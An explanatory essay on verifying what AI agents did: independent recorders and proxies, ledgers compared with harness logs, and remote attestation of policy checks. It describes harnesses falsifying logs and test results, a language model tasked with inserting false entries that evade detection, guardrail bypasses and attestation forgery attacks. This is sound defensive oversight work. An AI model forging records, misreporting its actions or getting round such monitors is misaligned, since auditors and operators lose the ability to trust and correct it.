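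A recorder, like a log witness, is outside the harness, but it reads the traffic itself and writes its own entries. Under Mih's *CLL* draft, a witness only compares checkpoints, and the operator still writes every entry. If the harness leaves a payment out of its log, five honest witnesses will still countersign the log, but the recorder will have its own entry for the payment. However, the recorder has to see invoices and prices that a witness never sees.

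### Where the recorder sits

A harness can write anything in its log, but it has to call the model to get the agent's next step and act on the environment to carry that step out. Dai and colleagues put a recorder at both points. On the model side, all traffic passes through a proxy, a relay server that copies each request and reply. On the environment side, software logs every process the harness starts and every file it changes. The copies go into a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

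Suppose the model proposes a payment of $48,000. The proxy copies the proposal to the ledger as it passes to the harness. The harness sends the payment and reports the result in its next request to the model, and the proxy copies that request too. If the harness's log lists the payment as $9,000, the ledger still shows that the model proposed $48,000.

The auditor's software compares the two records in both directions. Anything in the ledger but not in the log, such as a deleted payment, is an omission. The harness invented or changed anything that is in the log but not in the ledger, such as an "allow" message added to an otherwise complete log. Checking in only one direction would miss either the deleted payment or the added message.

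Each harness has its own log format, so the comparison can't look for identical files. Dai and colleagues wrote a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each format that splits the log into comparable pieces, such as one message or one tool result. They also exempted some text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message. The rest of the system took about 230 lines of code.

A collector outside the agent's reach may still depend on the harness. In *Agentic process evidence*, the agent can't touch the log store or the signing key, so it can't rewrite its history. But in the most direct setup, the collector receives its events from the harness, which can keep an event out of the record by not emitting it.

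Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose five recording points for multi-agent systems: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so removing entry 212 leaves a visible gap between 211 and 213. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that the numbering doesn't help with unrecorded channels. Before the system starts, the operator publishes a signed list of the channels it records and those it knows it doesn't record. If the firm had a second bank account without a recorder, the auditor could learn this before September rather than during a dispute.

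### Why the firm's own log cannot support the claim

The example of the 399 or 400 checked payments, in which an omission leaves the harness's log unchanged, is one case of a general argument by Zhao and colleagues. They start from four assumptions:

1. The audited party writes its own records. It may leave out an action but never records one that didn't happen.
2. An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge that record.
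3. A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.
4. A sound rule returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false.

Write $R(w)$ for the records an auditor reads if the month's history was $w$, and $V$ for the rule that turns records into a verdict. If two histories leave the same records, the rule has to give the same verdict for both:

$$R(w) = R(w') \;\Rightarrow\; V(R(w)) = V(R(w')).$$

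As in the example, a sound rule must return "undecidable" if the claim is true in $w$ and false in $w'$.

Suppose that, whatever happened in September, one more violating payment could have taken place without changing any independent record the auditor reads. If we add such a payment to any history in which the claim is true, and the harness omits it, the claim becomes false but the auditor reads the same records. A sound rule can't return "supported" when the claim is false, and it must return the same result for the same records, so it can't return "supported" when the claim is true either.

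Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change this result, because they cover only what the harness wrote. The auditor needs evidence that rules out the extra payment, such as an independent record of every payment. Financial auditors already use independent records this way when they trace confirmations from third parties into a company's books.

An auditor can still contradict the claim with only one unchecked payment and a complete record of checks, even without knowing how many other payments there were.

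The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is unrealistic, since a harness can easily write false entries. Dropping it doesn't make the firm's log more reliable, because it only adds histories that the auditor can't rule out. But it does make some contradictions less conclusive. If the only evidence that the agent sent a payment is an entry in the harness's log, an intruder might have invented that entry to embarrass the firm.

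The argument also sets a very high standard. Ordinary audits rely on samples and tolerate some risk of error, but Zhao and colleagues leave both aside. An auditor who knows that the firm has one bank account and that only a gateway holds the key might reasonably accept a small remaining doubt. But that judgement depends on the account and the key, so signing the harness's log more carefully wouldn't make it more reliable.

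### The March emails

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. The checkable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Version 3 of policy P-7 requires an authorization server to hold a prior approval for each one, given by a signed-in person and naming the recipient and the attachment's hash.

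The auditor gets three records: one written by the agent, the authorization server's log of approvals, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The agent's configuration shows that it has an approval step, but the auditor can't decide the March claim from the configuration alone, because a setting doesn't show which emails the agent sent.

For the first email, the server logged an approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. Both entries list the same recipient and attachment. This email complied with the policy. If the gateway's log were complete and every delivery in it had a matching approval, the two logs would support the March claim.

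A second email went to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it in the chat interface, but the server's complete log has no approval for it, so this one email contradicts the claim. The click may well have been genuine, but the policy requires an approval on the server, and the agent's own interface recorded the click.

The third email has no approval in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved to new storage. The auditor can't tell whether the email was never approved or the record of its approval was lost, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

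Finally, the gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the same account. This case too can't be decided until another record, such as a client identifier logged by the gateway, shows who sent the email. An independent record can prove that something happened without showing whether the agent did it, so the purchasing firm should give its agent a bank login that nobody else uses.

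Zhao and colleagues constructed these records for teaching and haven't tested whether auditors reach the right verdicts with their method. They advise every operator to name a second writer for each type of consequential action and to routinely compare that writer's record with the agent's log.

### Sixteen frameworks without a second writer

Today's agent software doesn't have a second party write its logs by default. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that thirteen keep no append-only audit log. The other three do, but the framework itself writes the log, and in one case also computes the log's checksum.

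A language model made these judgements by reading each framework's source code three times and citing a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen and found no record that an outsider could check. Human reviewers checked verdicts on other properties, but not on this one. They agreed with the model on 26 of 33, just below the 80% the researchers had required, so the paper makes no claims about those properties.

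The finding on outside records is still fairly solid, because the code is public and a single counterexample would refute it. It doesn't cover Claude Code, whose source isn't public, or anything individual firms have added themselves.

Records can be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 ordinary runs with the model GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, and 19 of the runs had at least one gap. The records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because the ledger contained the missing calls.

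Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. An honest purchasing firm whose logging had a similar fault could give its auditor an incomplete log and believe it was complete.

### Careful readers miss most changes

Dai and colleagues tested whether an expert reading a log would notice if something was wrong. They used 115 pairs of records, each with one genuine record and one in which a single message or tool result had been removed, changed or added. Readers saw one record at a time.

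Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones. DeepSeek V4 also detected 49% but wrongly flagged 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Panels of three people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

In 74% to 91% of runs, the same models correctly named the fault the agent had been trying to fix, so a log can be very useful even to a reader who cannot check it. But when asked how much of their quoted evidence rested on more than the agent's own words, the models overestimated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points.

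Giving the models the ledger as well as the log didn't make them better at naming the fault. The researchers used software to check the two records against each other for alterations, and didn't ask the models to do this.

### Comparing the log with the ledger

Their first test used the 28 runs in which they had made aider falsify its own log without breaking its hash chain. Comparing the log with the ledger exposed all 28 falsehoods.

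They then altered copies of records from finished runs, in which five harnesses had each worked on fourteen coding tasks. An auditor has to judge an unfamiliar record without seeing the original, so the later tests imposed the same condition.

| Test | Altered records detected | Genuine records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifies its log during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs used to develop the rules, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | not measured |
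| New runs with DeepSeek V4, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with later ones added |
| New runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The last column counts false alarms from the search for invented or changed entries. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 genuine records, but it was correct to do so because SWE-agent tool calls were missing from them. The total of 52 in the last row includes five omissions that the researchers could count only after fixing a fault in their scoring script.

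The 37 false alarms are the weakest result. Most had the same harmless cause, which is that a run's last tool result often isn't sent back to the model, so it appears in the log but not on the model side of the ledger. The researchers had exempted this case for one harness and extended the exemption to two others after seeing the records, so the drop from 37 false alarms to 1 partly reflects rules fitted to the test.

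The result of 0 out of 84 doesn't have this problem, because the researchers had published the rules and exemptions to their repository before the runs began. The rules could still detect mismatches. When the researchers deliberately compared genuine records with the ledger of a different task, all 199 failed. But the model was the only new element in this test, since the rules already covered the three harnesses' formats. An auditor using a new harness should expect something closer to the 37 until someone has identified its harmless quirks.

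The test found no false alarms in 140 genuine records, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which may be too high for a busy agent. The 84 runs averaged about eight model calls each. If the purchasing firm's million calls came in runs of that length, it would produce about 119,000 records a month, and about 2,400 of them would be false alarms at that rate. If the auditor compared only the runs behind the 400 large payments, there would be about eight false alarms.

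Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. All 65 attempts with new text failed. Another 35 repeated something the agent had said, and all passed, because the rules checked only whether the ledger contained the text. In a payment log, the equivalent would be copying a genuine "allow" to make a second, identical payment look approved.

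The researchers changed the rules so that each ledger entry could account for only one log entry, with an exception for tool results that harnesses legitimately store twice. The new rules stopped all 50 attempts in a second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness, where the original rules had flagged none.

### When the harness lies to the model too

A harness can falsify the model side of the ledger by sending the model the same false information it writes to its own log. Dai and colleagues built such a harness for coding tasks. When a test failed, extra software changed the result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The proxy then accurately copied the false result into the ledger.

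Only the environment's records showed what had happened. The operating system had logged the real exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes to indicate success or failure. Of the 14 runs, 11 had a failed test to disguise, and the exit code exposed the lie in all 11. It raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

More evidence from the party being checked can make a reader's judgment less accurate. In two runs where the code still didn't work at the end, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly said it didn't when it had only the harness's log, but changed its answer when it also received the ledger containing the false result. Two runs are far too few to establish a tendency, but they illustrate the danger of treating two copies of one statement as independent confirmation.

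An exit code shows only success or failure, so it wouldn't catch a harness that changed the amount of a successful payment, but the bank's statement would. For the $48,000 payment, the auditor would want the proxy's copy of what the model proposed and the bank's record of what it paid.

### What the recorder would miss at the purchasing firm

The tests assumed that the harness could reach the model only through the proxy. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by running each harness in an isolated part of the operating system whose only connection led to the proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded.

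That was easy for coding tasks on local files. A purchasing agent also has to reach the bank, its suppliers and various databases, and each connection needs a recorder. A harness can send a payment over the network without starting a new process or changing a file, so the environment-side logs from these tests might not show it. The firm would need either the bank's own record or a gateway that records each payment order before it reaches the bank.

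The script that sent the $26,000 would have been easier to catch. The agent wrote it, so its text would have passed through the proxy in one of the model's replies. Process-monitoring software would also have detected it starting.

The policy check is harder to verify. If it runs inside the harness, it can return "allow" without sending anything to the model or starting another process, so records of model calls and processes wouldn't show whether it ran. The auditor could confirm all 400 payments and rerun the policy on each, but couldn't establish that the firm had checked them beforehand. To prove that, the firm has to move the check to a gateway outside the harness, where another party can record the payment order and the verdict before the money leaves.

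All the experimental runs were coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes. They give little indication of how many harmless mismatches would arise with a purchasing agent, which may wait days for an approval, resume after a restart, or summarise its own history to save space. The runs do show that the comparison works on five real log formats, and no one has shown as much for payment agents.

The researchers also assumed that whoever ran the ledger was honest. The harness could add only its own entries and couldn't delete any, but the database's owner could remove these restrictions and erase or replace the contents. An outside timestamp would expose later changes to old entries, but not entries that were false when first written. Sardianos and colleagues conclude more generally that no design can defeat a dishonest recorder within a single organisation. At best, a design can make the recorder's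 account conflict with one kept elsewhere.

### Copies held by the model provider

If the firm rents its model, the provider has received every request and produced every reply, so its copies would show whether the firm had rewritten the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. The comparison gave the same findings on every run when it used these copies instead of the ledger.

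Coverage was worse for the two harnesses added later, cline and opencode, which receive replies piece by piece. The provider returned copies of 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. Every returned copy matched, but about a quarter of the calls had no copy to compare.

The copies may also expire before anyone asks for them. The researchers collected theirs within 24 hours. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause that lets OpenAI keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, with some exceptions. An auditor arriving in mid-October might find nothing from early September, so somebody has to collect the copies during the month.

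Some customers arrange for the provider to keep even less. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Its developer documentation describes another option, which keeps customers' content out of abuse-monitoring logs except for some images and files. A firm with confidential supplier prices has good reasons to choose zero retention, but the provider then has no copy to serve as evidence.

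Dai and colleagues looked up each call by its identifier. If the firm supplies the identifiers, it can leave out calls it wants to hide, and the rest will still match. The auditor would need a complete list of calls, or at least a count to compare with the ledger, and should get it directly from the provider. Even then, the firm could use a second provider for the calls it wanted to hide.

### Who should run the recorder

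The parties that could keep a second record differ in what they would learn about the firm and in how much an outsider should trust them.

| Who keeps the record | Confidential content they would see | Main weakness for an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Another team at the firm | potentially everything, but nothing leaves the firm | the same managers control both records |
| The model provider | prompts and replies, which it already receives | it doesn't see what the bank did, and its copies may expire |
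| The bank or another service the agent calls | the orders sent to that service | it doesn't see other services or the policy check |
| A customer | potentially everything, including other customers' orders and supplier prices | it may have its own interest in a dispute |
| The auditor or a contractor it appoints | potentially everything, under a duty of confidentiality | the auditor would be judging evidence it had collected itself |

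Another team at the same firm is the easiest second party to use, and it protects well against a faulty harness or an agent that misbehaves. It also helps after the break-in of 20 September if the intruder can't reach the second team's machines. In the email case, the authorization server and the mail gateway belong to other teams at the firm, and the argument depends on the assumption that these teams are honest. An outside auditor who suspects the firm's management can't assume that. The firm could use remote attestation to let the auditor verify which software the recorder runs, but the firm would still decide which traffic reached the recorder.

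A customer is a poor choice to record all the firm's transactions, because it would learn what its competitors buy and what the firm pays its suppliers. It could reasonably record only the transactions that concern it, and those records wouldn't establish a claim about all 400 payments.

Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the payment claim, those might be the payee, amount, time, policy version and verdict. A recorder at the payment gateway could store these and discard the rest, so that a later leak could reveal much less. Whoever runs the gateway would still briefly handle the full payment order.

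The services that the agent calls could also sign receipts, as *Notarized Agents* proposes. Each service encrypts its receipts so that only the agent's owner can read them, then publishes them in a public log. A receipt is 467 bytes and took about 0.45 milliseconds to create on a laptop. Outsiders can still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts carry the same token reference.

In this case the firm is the owner, so it would have to decrypt the receipts for the auditor. The auditor could ask the public log for every receipt issued to the agent and insist that the firm decrypt them all. But the log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would still pass every check. *Notarized Agents* acknowledges this, and also that an agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts. It reports that no services had adopted the system when the paper appeared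 in 2026.

The firm doesn't need a recorder for all million calls to support the payment claim. The auditor can get the statement directly from the bank, which already sees the payments and so learns nothing new. The auditor also needs a record of the checks. An outside contractor could run a gateway that applies the policy to payments above $10,000 and records the verdicts, while the bank refuses large payments from any other source. The contractor would see 400 payment orders a month and none of the lookups. The firm could no longer fake the checks alone, though the contractor could still collude with it.

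## Remote attestation of the software that ran

The bank's statement can't show whether the firm checked its September payments with version 3 of the policy or with the faulty build that has a $100,000 threshold. An outside contractor who ran the payment gateway would know, but would also see every large payment order. With remote attestation, the firm can run the gateway itself, and the processor signs a report on which software it loaded.

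*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) gives the example of a bank that refuses to transact with any system it doesn't know to be in a good state. The firm's bank could apply this rule to payments above $10,000. The firm's machine would then be the attester and the bank the relying party. The verifier would need reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.

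One company can play several of these roles. If the firm also runs the verifier and tells the bank only that the machine passed, the bank still has to take the firm's word. The bank or the auditor should therefore appraise the evidence itself or choose who does. Free software is available for this, including Veraison, which Sokolov recommends.

### Measuring a machine as it starts

Measurement has to begin with code that an attacker can't easily change, usually a small program in read-only memory. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, this program hashes the bootloader and then starts it, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. The kernel can do the same for an application such as the firm's harness. Each program is hashed before it runs, so a tampered program can't hide its own measurement.

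A TPM stores the results in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only add a measurement $m$ to what is already there:

$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m).$$

This is the same construction as a hash chain, except that the chip keeps only the latest value. With the toy hash from the three payments, each new value is $(10 \times \text{PCR} + m)^2 \bmod 97$. If the firmware, bootloader, kernel and harness have the measurements 5, 7, 3 and 8, the register starts at 0 and goes to 25, 89, 12 and finally 88. If someone replaces the harness with a version whose measurement is 9, the register ends at 54 instead. The replacement can add more measurements afterwards, but with SHA-256 nobody knows how to choose them so that the register returns to the expected value.

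The machine also keeps an ordinary list of everything it measured. The verifier recomputes the register's value from this list, so it can tell which component changed. The list needs no protection because an edited list would no longer produce the value stored in the chip.

The register shows what the machine loaded, but later events may leave no trace in it. If the intruder of 20 September gets in through a bug in the approved harness, the machine loads nothing new at startup and the register stays at 88. Otsuka and colleagues similarly note that an attested identity for a running program proves that a trusted process is on the network but can't guarantee what that process will do next.

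### Signing the measurements together with an outcome

To get the register values to the verifier, the TPM signs them in a *quote*. The verifier first sends a nonce $n$, a random number it has never used before, and the TPM returns

$$Q = \text{Sign}_k(\text{PCR values},\, n),$$

where $k$ is a signing key held by the chip. Without the nonce, the firm could obtain one quote from a correctly configured machine on 1 September and present it for the rest of the month.

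A quote on its own isn't connected to any payment. Sokolov therefore has the harness combine the nonce with a hash of the outcome $o$, in simplified form

$$d = H\big(H(o) \,\|\, n\big),$$

and puts $d$ in the field where the nonce would go. If the outcome is "allow, $9,000" and someone later changes it to "allow, $48,000", $d$ changes too and the quote no longer matches. The technique isn't new. Intel's earlier SGX technology has a field for the same purpose, as Sokolov acknowledges.

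Like an HSM, the TPM signs whatever value the running software gives it, so the quote is valid even if the software misread an invoice. If a language model generated the outcome, an auditor also can't reproduce it from the quote, because the model's output is usually partly random. Sokolov explains that a rerun would require the sampling settings, the state of the random number generator and identical numerical software.

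An auditor who arrives in October was not there in September to send 400 nonces. Instead of nonces, RFC 9334 also allows timestamps from synchronised clocks, or shared values that change at intervals. The firm could use its log witnesses' signatures as the shared values. Each minute a witness countersigns the latest checkpoint. The firm can't predict that signature, so a quote that contains the signature's hash must be newer than the signature. If the next checkpoint covers the quote, the quote must be older than that checkpoint. The auditor then knows to within a minute or two when the machine was in the approved state.

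### Sokolov's four cases

Sokolov ran the protocol in 2026 on a single workstation with swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated startup filled four registers, one with a placeholder for the model's hash. The harness's record was also synthetic. He then gave the verifier four cases.

| Case | What he changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | nothing | "Attested": valid signature, expected registers |
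| Changed model | a different measurement in the model's register | "Contested": valid signature, unexpected register |
| Replayed quote | the first case's quote, sent in answer to a new nonce | "Expired": the nonce didn't match |
| Forged outcome | a different outcome, presented with the first case's quote | rejected before any verdict |

The test kept the authorisation fixed and varied only the platform. Attestation adds most in the case of the changed model, because the record of the action still looked properly authorised. Sokolov would show a reviewer two verdicts side by side, one on whether somebody authorised the action and one on the platform, so that an "authorised" action on a "contested" platform would stand out.

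All four results show that the protocol works as designed, but they aren't evidence that hardware protects it. An emulated TPM is an ordinary program, so whoever controls the machine can copy its key and sign any register values. The verifier was also a stand-in, which checked the signature, the nonce and the registers but not whether a chip maker had vouched for the key. A full verifier should make that check and therefore reject a quote from an emulator. Sokolov acknowledges these limits and names a test on real hardware, with a real model file, as the next step.

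### Processors that attest to a tenant's software

On a rented virtual machine, the TPM is usually the cloud provider's software, so the firm would do better to start from the processor. Intel's SGX protected single processes, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. It works roughly like this:

1. The provider's host software loads the firm's disk image.
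2. The processor hashes the image's starting contents and encrypts the machine's memory with a key the host software doesn't have.
3. A program inside asks for an attestation report, which contains the hash, the version of the processor's firmware and a short field for the program's own data.
4. The processor signs the report with a key that the chip maker's certificates cover.

The firm needs no HSM to sign the report or its log. The processor holds the key that signs the report, and the program creates its own key pair inside the TEE when it starts. The program then puts a hash of the public key in the free field of the report. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to let outsiders send encrypted files to a TEE. For the purchasing firm, one report at startup would link the key to the build, and the key could then sign a month of checkpoints. These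 signatures would also show which build requested them, whereas a signature from a rented key service shows only that an authorised account requested it.

According to Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA has shipped a GPU with similar protection, the H100, since 2023. Google announced in May 2025 that its cloud customers could use H100s in confidential clusters. The GPU has its own attestation, but SecurityWeek reports that it relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, so a break there undermines both. The purchasing firm needs such a GPU only if it runs an open model itself. If it rents a model through an API, attestation can cover its harness and policy check but not the provider's model.

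### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing system to what the firm needs. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers, much as the firm's policy check screens payments. A developer may claim that an agent uses a guardrail when it doesn't.

In this design, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's input and output. The TEE measures the wrapper before the developer loads the agent's private instructions. For each answer $r$ to a request $x$, the wrapper obtains an attestation that includes its own measurement and $H(x, r)$. A user can compute the expected measurement from the public code and compare it with the attested one without seeing the private instructions.

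Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines whose attestations are signed by Amazon rather than a processor maker. Running in the enclave lengthened the guardrail's and the agent's response times by 25% to 38%, but individual times varied so much that these percentages are rough. Each attestation took about 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to check. At that rate, producing attestations for the firm's 400 large payments would take about 39 seconds of machine time a month, and for all 1,000,000 calls about 27 hours. The enclave also needed a much larger and more expensive machine, because its whole software environment has to fit in memory.

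The researchers also modified the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the verifier detected every change. As with Fernandez's forged log entries, this result shows little beyond a correct implementation.

A genuine attestation can still accompany a harmful answer. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, caught 54% of unsafe content in their data, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and look for wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the attestation as proof of safety. The firm's rule about approved suppliers is harder to evade with clever wording, but anyone who knows the threshold can still split an $18,000 payment in two to stay below it.

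They also identify a weakness that matters more for the firm. The TEE doesn't measure the private part of the agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the enclave may be able to bypass the guardrail while the attestation remains valid. They suggest allowing only instructions that can't execute as code, but a purchasing agent that writes its own scripts wouldn't meet that restriction. If the firm put the agent and the policy check in one enclave, the script that sent the $26,000 might run there too, so the check should have its own TEE.

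### Attested audits of a model

An audit also produces claims that outsiders can't verify, because the developer won't hand over its model and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the developer and the auditor each encrypt their files for the same TEE. The TEE runs the test and attests to the result and to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the attestation goes into a public log. Later, a user can receive each reply with an attestation that it came from the model that got that result. In an optional first step, a TEE makes a smaller version of the model and attests that it came from the original.

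Schnabl and colleagues' prototype generated 1.84 tokens a second with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, while an ordinary GPU running the uncompressed model generated 202. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU. The same compressed model generated only 2.04 tokens a second on the same number of processor cores outside the enclave, so the enclave itself reduced speed by about a tenth. They expect an overhead as small as five times with confidential GPUs, which they didn't test.

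The purchasing firm could use this method for its policy check. An auditor could prepare 1,000 test payments, including split payments and invoices in pounds, and run them against the firm's build inside a TEE. The firm wouldn't learn the test cases in advance, and the auditor wouldn't need the firm's source code. The attested result would apply only to that build, and the reports from September would show whether the firm was using it.

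### TRACE, a common format for attested records

Each of these projects has its own record format. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to be a standard format. OPAQUE (2026), a confidential computing company, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August. Imran Siddique, who created the Agent Governance Toolkit, leads the work.

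The example record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) describes a payment agent. It gives the processor type, the software measurement, the hash and version of the policy files, and whether the policy was enforced. It also includes a hash and count of the tool calls, a verifier's appraisal, a link to a public log and the signer's public key. The format builds on existing standards, including RFC 9334 for the roles and SCITT for the log.

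If a developer forgot to load any rules, a dashboard might still display "governed", but the policy hash in the record wouldn't match version 3. The call count, three in the example, would reveal a missing entry in the transcript, but not a payment the agent sent by another route.

An auditor should trust some fields more than others. The processor measures the software, but the software supplies most of the other fields, so the policy hash is only as reliable as the program that computed it. The example also includes a hash of a Claude model's weights, which a firm that rents a closed model would have to copy from the provider.

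TRACE is still a draft that may change before version 1.0. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of its software library within ten weeks, but downloads don't show how many firms produce records or how many auditors read them. TRACE can't prove what agents did in the parts of their work that the measured software can't observe, so the claim by OPAQUE's chief executive that it can prove what agents "actually did" is too broad.

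The IETF is considering a narrower format. The February draft *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed record of an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning that an attester can include in its evidence.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Attestation already works in a large consumer service. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the software images its servers run, so researchers can inspect them, and records their hashes in a public log. The user's device automatically checks each server's attestation and sends an encrypted request only if the server's software is in that log, so Apple can't switch to unpublished software and keep receiving requests.

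Schnabl and colleagues compare their own public build environment to Apple's. Apple differs from the purchasing firm in two ways that limit the comparison. It has published source code for only some components, so researchers have to study the rest in compiled form. Its servers also use its own chips, so Apple is both the operator and the endorser. The purchasing firm at least depends on a chip maker with no stake in the firm's payments.

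Meta has built a similar system for WhatsApp, called Private Processing. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that Private Processing was among the systems affected by a weakness in how attestation connects to encrypted network traffic. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a user's device can verify a genuine server and still send its data to another machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

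The weakness mainly endangers secrets in transit. An auditor who reads September's records sends no secrets, and each outcome is tied directly to a quote. A bank that accepts payments over an attested connection, however, should require every payment order to be signed with the key named in the attestation report.

### Which program does the hash stand for?

An attestation report identifies a build by its hash. The auditor can't use the hash until someone shows that it belongs to a program that does what the firm promised. If the firm supplies the reference value itself, it could supply the hash of the build with the $100,000 threshold, and every report would match. The measurement also has to cover the settings file that holds the threshold.

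The easiest solution is to publish the source code and build instructions so that anyone can produce the same file and compare hashes. Users in Jin and colleagues' work get the expected measurement this way. The build must be reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same bytes, and many build tools don't guarantee this without extra work. A firm that doesn't want to publish its code could let a reviewer inspect it in confidence, build it and sign the hash.

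Somebody still has to read the code. Jin and colleagues expect most users to rely on the wider community's judgement instead of studying a guardrail themselves. The firm's payment rule might be a few dozen lines, which an auditor can read in an afternoon. The operating system under it has millions of lines, and a bug in any of them might let an intruder change the check after startup. Putting as little as possible in the TEE therefore helps. A separate gateway with a minimal operating system is much easier to review than the whole harness.

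Software updates give the auditor more to check. If the firm installs five security patches in September, the auditor will see up to six different hashes and has to know that each was acceptable on the days it ran. Forbidding patches would be worse. The firm could register the hash of every new build in a public log before using it, so that at least nobody can add a hash later to cover software that has already run.

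### Flaws that let a host forge reports

The third premise is that only a genuine processor in the reported state can produce a valid report. Researchers have shown several times that this premise can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious cloud host could use it to read a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports without touching the hardware. AMD confirmed the flaw and issued firmware updates for three generations of its server processors.

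In September 2026 the same research project published another attack, XCA's *Mior* (2026), which also needs only software and lets a malicious host forge reports. A year and a half earlier, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD's processors checked updates to their internal code with an insecure hash, which allowed malicious updates.

Each report includes the firmware version, so a verifier can reduce the risk from known flaws by rejecting reports from outdated firmware. Old evidence is harder to deal with. Suppose the firm's reports from September are valid, and in December researchers announce a flaw that existed in September. The signatures can't show whether anyone used the flaw before the announcement. The outside checkpoints would still prove that the reports existed in September, which would rule out forgery by anyone who learned of the flaw in December.

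Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same work on several kinds of TEE, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. A forger would have to break every kind to fool a careful reader. But the data would be less confidential, because breaking any one kind reveals it. The extra computing would cost little for 400 payment checks a month.

### Physical access to the server

The fourth premise is that nobody tampers with the machine itself. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack that uses a device attached to a server's memory to recover the attestation keys of Intel server processors with up-to-date security status. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work. With such a key, an attacker can sign reports for software that never ran in a TEE. The researchers also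 passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. AMD's processors are vulnerable too, though there the researchers extracted keys from a protected virtual machine, not the chip's attestation key.

An attack disclosed in September 2026 is cheaper and quicker. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small board that someone can install in minutes and that can lead to forged reports on Intel's TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP is less affected. The attacker also needs control of the server's software. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the board costs under $200 and a simple software patch isn't feasible.

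Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for these products, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research didn't change this position. The position is defensible for a processor sold to data centres with guards and locked racks. But Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs depend on the operator for physical security, while people adopt them for many applications precisely because they don't trust the operator.

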